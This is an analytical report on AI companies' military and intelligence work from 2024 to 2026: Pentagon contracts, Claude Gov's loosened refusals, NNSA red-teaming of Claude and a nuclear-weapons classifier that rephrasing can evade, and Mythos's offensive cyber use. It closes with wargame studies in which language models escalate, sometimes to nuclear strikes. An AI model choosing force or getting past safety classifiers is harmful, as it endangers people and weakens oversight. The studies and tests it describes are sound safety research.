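In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon agreed to offer Claude inside Palantir's software on a network cleared for secret information. Palantir was already running Maven, a platform that helps military forces find targets. The arrangement made Anthropic the first frontier developer on classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). By March 2026 American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, according to two people familiar with the technology cited in *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*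 (2026).

### Meta opens Llama to American forces

Meta publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its Llama models, so anyone can download a copy and run it privately. Meta's only control over those copies is a licence, which prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage".

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had ignored this. The six, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body, had further trained an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the new model ChatBIT and intended it to answer questions on military matters. They reported that it did better than some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this. There was no evidence that the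 Chinese military had put ChatBIT into service. Meta called the use unauthorised and dismissed the Llama model as a single, outdated version.

Three days later Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American agencies working on "defense and national security applications" and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. It did the same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 for NATO and several other allies. Meta kept its general ban but exempted these users. It would have needed more than three days to assemble that many partners, so the Reuters report probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision.

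Oracle was using Llama to process aircraft maintenance records, while another contractor, Scale AI, was adapting it to plan operations and find an adversary's vulnerabilities. Scale's advertisement for its version, Defense Llama, showed the model recommending bombs to use against a concrete building. Targeting specialists who reviewed the answer for The Intercept called it worthless.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the democratic world would benefit if American open models beat Chinese ones. Open release is an awkward way to gain a military lead because both sides get the same weights at the same time, but it may still spread American technology and standards among allies. Meta's permission mattered mostly to law-abiding American contractors, who would have respected its ban on military use. The ban did little to restrain others, as the Chinese researchers' use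 of Meta's model had already shown.

### OpenAI and Anduril

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes drones, interceptors and the software that connects them. The two would improve systems that "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". When a base is under attack, its operators may receive data from radar, cameras and radio sensors all at once, and have a minute or less to tell birds from drones carrying explosives. The companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone attacks to combine such data quickly and leave operators with less to sort through.

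OpenAI said the work was purely defensive and concerned only uncrewed aircraft. The Washington Post reported that some employees asked in internal messages how the company would prevent the technology from being used against crewed aircraft, and that one complained the company was playing down the implications of doing business with a weapons manufacturer.

Counter-drone defence is among the easier military uses to justify. The target is a machine, the attack is already under way, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts many supervised defences of this kind from senior review. But OpenAI had ruled out helping armed forces use weapons or destroy property, and shooting down a drone with an interceptor does both. OpenAI could answer that its model only interprets sensor data, while Anduril's equipment does the shooting. Google made much the same argument in 2018, when it told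 staff that its Maven software would not launch anything.

OpenAI stretched its rule further in early 2026, when it joined a team in the drone-swarm contest from which Google withdrew. OpenAI's models were to turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions, and the company considered this consistent with its usage policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Elon Musk's xAI also entered the contest, although Musk had signed open letters against autonomous weapons in 2015 and 2017. xAI appears never to have published a ban on military work.

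### Google deletes its exclusions and Anthropic builds Claude Gov

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the entire list of applications it had promised in 2018 not to pursue. It replaced the ban on technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Anyone could have checked a new Google product against the old weapons rule, at least in clear cases. The new wording describes how Google will make decisions and does not rule out any product in advance.

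Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by pointing to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They did not mention R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released two weeks earlier, but it must have been on their minds because it was close to the best American models at reasoning.

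Anthropic went from permitting certain uses to building models for them. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It said the models would "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages that matter to those agencies. Reason's *Pentagon Awards up to $200 Million to AI Companies* cited a description of the models as having "looser guardrails".

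Some loosening makes sense here. A public chatbot has good reason to be cautious when a stranger pastes in a document marked secret, but intelligence analysts routinely work with such documents, and a model that refuses to handle them is useless for that work. Outsiders, however, cannot tell how far the loosening goes. Refusals are one of a model's safeguards, and Claude Gov showed that a developer would change them for a government customer. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon later drafted a clause asking OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", though both deny that it is in the final contract.

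### Developers in France and China

The French developer Mistral had no pledge against military use to delete. It has released many of its models under an open licence that doesn't limit their use, so any army can use them. In February 2025 it also formed a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company that makes strike drones, to develop models that take in images and language and produce actions. Such a model might let an operator direct a machine in ordinary speech and let the machine interpret images from its camera. In December 2025 France's armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement giving all its services access to Mistral's models, to run on infrastructure under French control.

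French officials mostly defended this on grounds of sovereignty. They wanted a supplier that no foreign government could order to cut them off, and they were as likely to have the United States in mind as China. Their concern about depending on companies that answer to the US government differs from the Pentagon's concern about depending on private companies.

Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state expects civilian technology to serve the armed forces. A 2017 law also obliges organisations to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company would find it far harder than an American one to hold a red line against its government. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET found 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies or universities without a long history of defence business.

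DeepSeek's case shows how hard it can be to establish what a company has done. The licence for its early models banned their use "for military use in any way", but DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open licence without that ban. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented an unmanned military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek's technology, and Reuters later found a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models. None of this required DeepSeek's help, just as ChatBIT had not required Meta's. But in June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official did not release evidence that outsiders could check, and DeepSeek did not comment.

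The US government put another Chinese developer, Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for aiding China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. It seems safe to conclude that the Chinese military uses Chinese language models widely. It is much less clear how closely the developers cooperate with the military, or whether any has tried to refuse.

### What the companies agreed to in the 2025 contracts

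OpenAI received its Pentagon contract in June 2025, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) noted, though people usually date all four contracts to July, when CDAO announced them together. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, or $800 million in all. The combined ceiling exceeds the roughly $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts that Fortune (2024) counted for the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

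The ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend, and its publicly recorded commitments are about a hundredth of that. It set aside $1,999,998 for OpenAI at the start, and HigherGov, which tracks federal contracts, still listed a total of about $2.0 million at the end of March 2026. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same opening figure for Google. Money for later or classified work may be recorded elsewhere. Still, the companies probably did not sign for the immediate revenue. Much of the Pentagon's AI spending has so far gone to Palantir and Anduril, according to the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, and a developer that wanted a share of it needed a way to enter that market.

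OpenAI and the Pentagon described the same contract differently. OpenAI, quoted in insideHPC's *OpenAI Wins $200M Contract Targeting Defense Department Efficiency* (2025), said the contract would improve health care for service members, help staff look through purchasing data and support "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon referred to "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains" in its notice.

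More detail came out in September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). The Intercept had sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily blacked out. The non-profit has posted them on its website. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and warfighting.

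All four contracts contain a section on sharing information. The Pentagon could give the companies data sets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how their models performed and what was likely to come next. Google would also report on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of these briefings would be classified.

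The stated purpose of the Pentagon's briefings was to "inform development / release of technologies", and the contracts included plans to refine the models repeatedly for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Anthropic wrote of building prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the military's own material. A developer that does this is no longer just selling the military the same tool it sells to everyone else, a distinction Google had treated as important in its 2018 principles.

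The companies' engineers and policy specialists would also join Pentagon staff in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis and decide what to do at each turn. Google was to lead several seminars on responsible use of AI. These parts of the contracts are the most likely to make people safer, because an engineer who watches officers use a model in a simulated crisis can point out when they trust it too much, and officers can learn where it fails before a real crisis.

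The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their own upcoming models. Khlaaf, now at the AI Now Institute, objected that this gives the seller a conflict of interest, and that developers' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focused on risks that make them look good. She wanted independent assessors instead. The Pentagon would be foolish not to ask developers, who know things about unreleased models that no one else can, but their answers are no substitute for testing. It is uncertain how much testing there was. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how CDAO had vetted the four models before making the awards, the office did not fully answer. xAI's chatbot Grok had been praising Hitler on X less than a week before the July announcement.

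Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thought it inconsistent for companies to announce red lines on autonomous weapons after signing contracts that mention autonomous systems. Her first point is partly an inference, but a reasonable one because the contracts cover warfighting. Her second is weaker because the term "autonomous systems" can also include supply trucks and programs that patch computers. The Pentagon later added items to the contracts and blacked out their descriptions, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

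The public learned these details only because someone sued. Poulson, a journalist who follows defence contracts, explained that the Pentagon used an other transaction agreement, a type of contract that falls outside the normal federal purchasing rules and is exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website. Lawfare called the wider pattern "regulation by contract". Officials now negotiate privately with each supplier to settle questions that a legislature might have debated in public.

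### Whether democracies need the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the fullest case for supplying democratic armed forces. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, and use AI to gain a military advantage. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits if they joined. He reasons that powerful AI will probably decide future military contests and that autocracies will build it whatever others do. If a democracy's best developers refused to sell to it, it would face those autocracies with worse tools. In 2026 Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

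The record supports him on one point, that restraint by American companies did not produce restraint in China. China's government published a national AI plan with military aims in 2017, when hardly any American developer was selling language models to anyone. The ChatBIT researchers did their work while Meta's licence prohibited it, and the Chinese military was buying AI in 2023, when OpenAI still banned the use of its models for warfare. But this was never a very good test of whether China would copy American restraint, because only some companies had stayed out of military work, and the Pentagon was building Maven and other systems throughout.

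Critics answer that each company that enters the military market speeds up the arms race it cites as its reason for entering. International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma. A state arms itself to be safe, its rival cannot tell defence from preparation for attack and arms too, and both end up less secure. General-purpose models make this worse because a military can use them under the same contract to manage spare parts and to draw up target lists. If China's military sees OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sign up with the Pentagon, it has a stronger case for a larger budget, and the next American company then cites China's purchases as its reason for signing.

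There is little evidence that this loop has operated between the two countries. The Chinese military's adoption of DeepSeek seems better explained by the release of a good free model than by OpenAI's usage policy. The effect on American developers is easier to see. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced defence partnerships within about five weeks in late 2024, and Google dropped its exclusions two months later. Donald Trump's election and the example of Ukraine may have influenced all four at once. But each company that signed made it harder for the next to argue that staying out was normal, and gave the Pentagon another supplier. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies by May 2026. When Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause, the Pentagon could plan to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October,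 according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

People in a race are also bad at judging how close it is. Many of the first atomic scientists believed they were racing a German bomb programme that had in fact stalled. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States still greatly enlarged its own missile force over the next few years. Under the 2025 contracts, some of the Pentagon's information about foreign AI comes from companies that sell more when the threat looks larger. Those companies may well be right about China, but it would be prudent for the Pentagon to get an independent assessment too.

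Even if democracies need a lead, that does not justify dropping every limit. Google removed its exclusions on weapons and surveillance in the same edit and gave global competition as the reason for both, but monitoring a country's own residents does not help it stay ahead of China. Amodei drew roughly this distinction in January 2026, when he wrote that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The companies have also not applied the argument very strictly to themselves. In July 2025, according to Wired, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states and admitted that this would probably enrich dictators.

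Rivals can sometimes agree on a limit even while they compete. On 16 November 2024, twelve days after Meta allowed American forces to use Llama, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not set up a way to check that either side complies.

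## Office tools, safety testing and cyber defence: the least disputed work, 2023–2026

Few people object to a developer helping a defence agency do paperwork, check models for dangerous knowledge or fix security flaws in software. Google's 2018 principles allowed work on cybersecurity and recruitment but ruled out weapons, and OpenAI cited the repair of insecure software when it dropped its ban on military use in 2024. These uses mostly deserve their good reputation. But an agency can turn any of them into something more contentious without changing the model, and by 2026 there were signs of this happening.

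### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Until then, about 80,000 of them had been using generative AI, often on models the military had built itself. The platform passed a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. It offered only Google's Gemini until 31 August 2026, when it added ChatGPT and Grok. By then it had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

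Officials have been loose about what such totals mean. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that a million and a half people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September his deputy, James Mazol, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). That same week the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The two September totals are consistent only if Mazol's was out of date. His estimate of half a million regular users is probably the most informative number, and it is still very large.

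Much of the work is drudgery. Michael gave the examples of writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, and said the report could take five hours of staff time instead of 200. Nobody seems to have published measurements of such savings. One official told Vincent that twenty minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil did not connect to the official's inbox or let users build agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own). Yet the Pentagon says its staff have built more than 100,000 agents on the platform, so access may vary a good deal between offices.

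Most mistakes in this kind of work do little harm. If a model puts the wrong salary in a job description, somebody notices and corrects it. A report to Congress needs more care, because legislators use it to oversee the armed forces and may not know enough to spot an invented figure. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one in thirty users, and there was a waiting list. Some managers were pressing their staff to use the tools. Another official told Vincent that they refused to look at any work that had not gone through AI at least once.

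Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil can handle controlled unclassified information, which the government must protect although it is not secret. Examples include medical files and some engineering drawings. A thousand leave requests and travel bookings might together show which unit is about to deploy, though no single one does, and language models are good at combining scattered records.

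Logistics is harder to class as harmless, because getting fuel and ammunition to the right place is part of planning an attack. Timing an air strike is also much the same scheduling problem that a delivery company solves. Michael said in June that people still drew up target lists "independent of AI", but that AI could recommend when to strike a target they had chosen, taking into account the weather and the positions of American and allied forces.

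### Testing for knowledge that is itself secret

A developer can question its model to find out whether it could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but the developer can't check whether the answers are correct. The people who could check them work mostly in government laboratories, and the law forbids them to share what they know. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out, so a company's own physicists could get into legal trouble for writing accurate answers to compare with the model's.

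In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and tries to prevent others from acquiring them. NNSA specialists spent a year running adversarial tests on Claude models in a secure environment to see what help they would give. NNSA then listed signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear power, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it, but did not tell them why each sign mattered.

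Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a second AI system that reads conversations with Claude and labels them, much as a spam filter labels email. To test it without sharing users' private conversations with NNSA, the company used examples from NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled the prompts, NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

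Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were right. These percentages are consistent only if about 73% of the prompts were about weapons, whereas hardly any real users want to build a bomb. If the test had about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a perfect score on 80 cannot rule out a true false-alarm rate of 3% or slightly more.

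When dangerous conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are false. Suppose users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones. A classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 1,000 of the harmless conversations and nine or ten of the dangerous ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be a real case.

Anthropic had by then begun running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing events. Another system then summarised several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to clear them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude deliberately worrying prompts and did not know it was running. The company gave no error rates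 for real conversations, so it is still uncertain how well the classifier works in practice. Even on the artificial test, it misses about one weapons prompt in twenty. A determined person can also keep rephrasing, though each attempt is another chance to be caught.

This is one of the strongest cases for cooperating with a weapons agency. Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that developers assess their own models applies less here, because NNSA attacked the model and checked the labels. The public benefits whether or not the government ever buys Claude. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. However, anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without such a filter.

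Biology testing depends less on state secrets, since much of the dangerous knowledge is published and outside specialists can write many of the tests. Agencies can still add what they know about past weapons programmes and where those programmes failed. Realistic cyber tests have to run on defended networks, which agencies hold. Civilian bodies also do much of this work. Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute have attacked Anthropic's safeguards with direct access to its filters' scores, which let them refine each attempt. Anthropic found that months of contact revealed more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could.

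Safety testing can serve a second purpose when the tester also has a use for the dangerous skill. In June 2026 President Trump set up voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign networks, took a key role. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that its deputy director wanted access to "all" models. The NSA can probably judge a model's hacking skills better than anyone else in the US government, but it would also be among the first to want them. In Britain, many people think of the AI Security Institute as a safety tester, but the NSA's counterparts there have said that they have access to Anthropic's Mythos model through it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

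Anthropic's work with NNSA also went beyond testing. The two had been looking for ways to run Claude safely in top-secret environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic later cited the classifier when it described plans for broader scientific work with the Energy Department, including analysis of fifty years of the department's research. Most of that research is presumably civilian, but the same department runs the laboratories that design American warheads. A testing agreement that states its purpose and gives the agency no right to use the model for anything else would keep testing separate from other work.

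### Repairing software, and breaking into it

DARPA ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI could find and repair flaws in the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and armies depend on. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft contributed models or other support. In the final, the teams' automated systems found 77% of the flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 61%. Everyone who runs the repaired software benefits, including people in countries hostile to the United States, so it is hard to think of a defence project that helps more people.

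The models then improved quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It judged the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to about 40 organisations so that they could search their own systems first. It later extended access to 150. The American government also tested Mythos on its own classified systems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official confirmed a milder version, that it had found vulnerabilities, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

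The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American power plants and banks, had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, when other agencies already did, according to Axios. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the agency received the model around 10 June, though the White House had not yet set clear rules for its use. By July CISA was using it to scan government code for flaws, according to The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

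OpenAI reached governments through Trusted Access for Cyber, under which the developer checks who users are and then lets them do security work that its public models might refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and European Union bodies, all set up in about a month. OpenAI was also giving selected governments access to a biology model for biodefence, where defensive and offensive research can be hard to tell apart. Identity checks keep criminals out reasonably well, but a government that passes them may have offices that break into networks as well as offices that repair them.

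The NSA first used Mythos defensively, scanning its own systems and then Microsoft software that the government relies on, and later explored offensive operations, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Financial Times went further, reporting that the NSA was using the model for offensive work and that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers there, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations. These reports rest on anonymous sources, and neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published the terms.

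If the reports are right, Anthropic did not break the two red lines it was then defending against the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Breaking into foreign networks is also the NSA's lawful job, and it can reveal an attack in time to stop it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in CPO Magazine's *Inside Source Claims Anthropic Has Sent Mythos AI Engineers to NSA* that contractors with security clearances have always worked beside the people who run such operations. But when Anthropic first made exceptions for intelligence agencies in 2024, it kept its ban on "malicious cyber operations", and it is debatable whether government-authorised hacking counts as malicious. Many people who welcomed Mythos as a tool for defenders would not have expected this use.

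A flaw found for attack is useful only until it is fixed. If the NSA keeps one secret to use against Iran, American hospitals that run the same software stay exposed, whereas reporting it to the software's maker would make everyone safer. The US government has an interagency process for deciding which flaws to report. Officials designed it for flaws that human researchers found, usually slowly, and it may work badly when a model finds them in bulk. A developer could reasonably make reporting a condition of access to its model, at least for flaws in widely used civilian software. The agency would object that some of the most valuable targets run that software.

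### When access stops

An agency that relies on one supplier can suddenly lose access to its tools. The government itself led to such a loss in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic thought the order unwarranted but complied by disabling both models for all its customers. More than 100 security specialists asked the administration to lift the order, arguing that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, so the order deprived defenders of a tool while attackers still had others. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month, amid the Pentagon's dispute with the company.

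Michael told reporters in September that the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model" for classified work, whatever one thought of the dispute. A sole supplier could refuse a request or fall behind its rivals. By then, more than six months after the break, about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other developers. That is quick for a defence ministry, but it would be a long time in a war. The office platform had the same weakness for almost nine months, when it offered only Gemini. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform, but it arrived more than six months later.

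Using several suppliers is the obvious remedy, and developers have little ground to complain about it. But it weakens the limits they set, because the agency can take work that one developer refuses to another, as the Pentagon did with Maven.

### Does office work lead to the battlefield?

The Next Web criticised Google's gradual approach. Google supplied GenAI.mil with a chatbot in December 2025, added agents in March 2026 and agreed in April to provide Gemini on classified networks. The article concluded that each step was "individually defensible" but that the trajectory was not. Michael also described the Pentagon's own plan as gradual, but did not see that as a problem. "We're starting out with simpler use cases," he said, and they would become "more exquisite" as people gained experience and the right policies came into force.

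One step makes the next easier. Google's classified deal extended an existing contract, so nobody had to start a purchase from scratch. Staff who use Gemini for reports will ask for it on the secret network, where they do their other work, and Mazol has said that frontier models will spread to secret and top-secret systems. Each decision also looks like a small change from the last, so a manager who has approved agents for scheduling may find it hard to explain why the same agents should not schedule a bombing mission.

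The dates only partly support the view that office tools led AI companies gradually into military work. Google's July 2025 contract covered warfighting five months before GenAI.mil opened, so office tools did not draw the company into work it had thought was purely administrative. Anthropic was on classified networks in 2024, before the office platform existed. Small steps also did not make the next one inevitable, since Google left the drone-swarm contest and Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" clause. But the gradual approach seems to have made classified work feel routine to people inside the companies and the Pentagon who might otherwise have asked more questions.

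A developer that refuses office work for fear of where it leads would give up real benefits to prevent later work that it can refuse separately. It is more practical to put each step in a separate written contract, so that a company can turn down classified access and keep selling office tools. This protects the company only if the customer respects the separation. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk also covered uses that the two did not dispute.

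A published scope of use would let outsiders notice a change. It could list the networks a model runs on, the offices that may use it and the broad purposes allowed, without revealing operations. OpenAI published national security principles in July 2026, but principles apply to a company's conduct everywhere, so readers cannot use them to tell whether one agency has moved from repairing software to attacking it. The government would have to keep some uses secret, especially in intelligence, but could show those to a congressional committee.

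Renewed approval would require the agency and the developer to agree again before a model moves to a new network or a new kind of task. The Pentagon already has a similar rule for autonomous weapons, which need a new review after a substantial change. A developer that has reserved the right to approve new uses is also in a better position under Trump's June memorandum than one that withdraws a service later, because forces cannot yet be relying on an unapproved use. But approval takes time, and attackers may take advantage of the delay. CISA spent about two months without Mythos while other agencies had it, and there were still no clear rules for using the model when it arrived.

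## Whether language models escalate crises: experiments, 2023–2026

Advising during an international crisis is riskier work for a language model than doing paperwork or patching software, because a mistake can start or widen a war before anyone corrects it. Since 2023, researchers have studied this risk by having models run imaginary governments in simulations. The models often chose force, and sometimes nuclear weapons, but how often depended heavily on the simulation's rules and the wording of the question.

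### How AI could make a crisis worse

AI shortens the time between a sensor picking something up and a commander acting on it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that in the war with Iran, the Maven system reportedly gave senior American commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. That speed is useful once a war has begun, but in a standoff between two sides working this fast, each would have less time to find out whether the other's last move was an accident.

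Wrong assessments were a danger before language models existed. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for American missile launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with more than five missiles. Today's AI tends to make plausible mistakes, which an officer like Petrov would have less reason to doubt.

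Advice can also lean towards force. A planner who asks for three options and gets two air strikes and a blockade may never consider talks, even though a person makes the final choice. People may also accept a computer's advice more readily than its record justifies, which psychologists call automation bias. Better systems can make this worse. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

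Fear of a military AI system can do damage even if the system does not work. A government that believes its opponent's software can track its mobile missile launchers may scatter them or put them on alert, and the opponent may take this as preparation for an attack.

### Simulated nations and simulated experts, 2023–2024

Most experiments test whether a model tends to choose force. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the earliest, in which eight copies of the same model governed eight imaginary countries for 14 one-day turns. On each turn, every copy wrote its private reasoning and picked from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations (an invasion, a cyberattack and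 a neutral one) and ran each combination ten times.

The researchers gave each action a weight: −2 for conciliatory steps, 0 for routine ones, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. A country's escalation score for a turn was the sum of its actions' weights. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly by the end. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral situation. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. The models also kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed.

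A model can score higher while acting less violently, because seven acts of posturing add as much to the score as one violent attack. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged nearly 10 without taking any violent action. Llama-2-Chat averaged less than 5, although it made about six violent attacks per run and occasionally used nuclear weapons.

Nuclear use is easier to interpret. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose it in 30 runs each. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5 chose it about once per run, or in about 0.2% of its hundreds of actions. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, chose it in about 7% of its actions and once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." This model had not gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

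The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base suggests that this later training makes a model much less likely to escalate. The gap is also a reason to test military versions separately, since developers have changed how readily some of them refuse requests. The study has clear limits. Rivera and colleagues wrote conflicting ambitions into the countries' descriptions, so even the neutral situation was not very peaceful, and no people played the same game for comparison.

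Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Human vs. Machine*, using a different game. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and advised an American president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, a team recommended when American forces could fire and how they could use a new AI weapon. In the second, the team planned a response after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 games for each version of the instructions.

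GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. On the rest, the models differed from the experts and from one another. All three were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, a fairly restrained choice. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also gave the AI weapon a larger role, but only in picking targets.

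This study's findings are mixed, though people often cite it as proof that models are more aggressive than experts. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote out a team discussion before choosing, their choices became more aggressive and closer to the experts'. The experts were aggressive too. Human teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second about 94% of the time.

The way the study's models responded to instructions is a better reason for worry. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model. Lamparth and colleagues also found a "farcical harmony" among the simulated players,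 who hardly ever disagreed, so a staff consulting these models partly to hear objections would have heard few.

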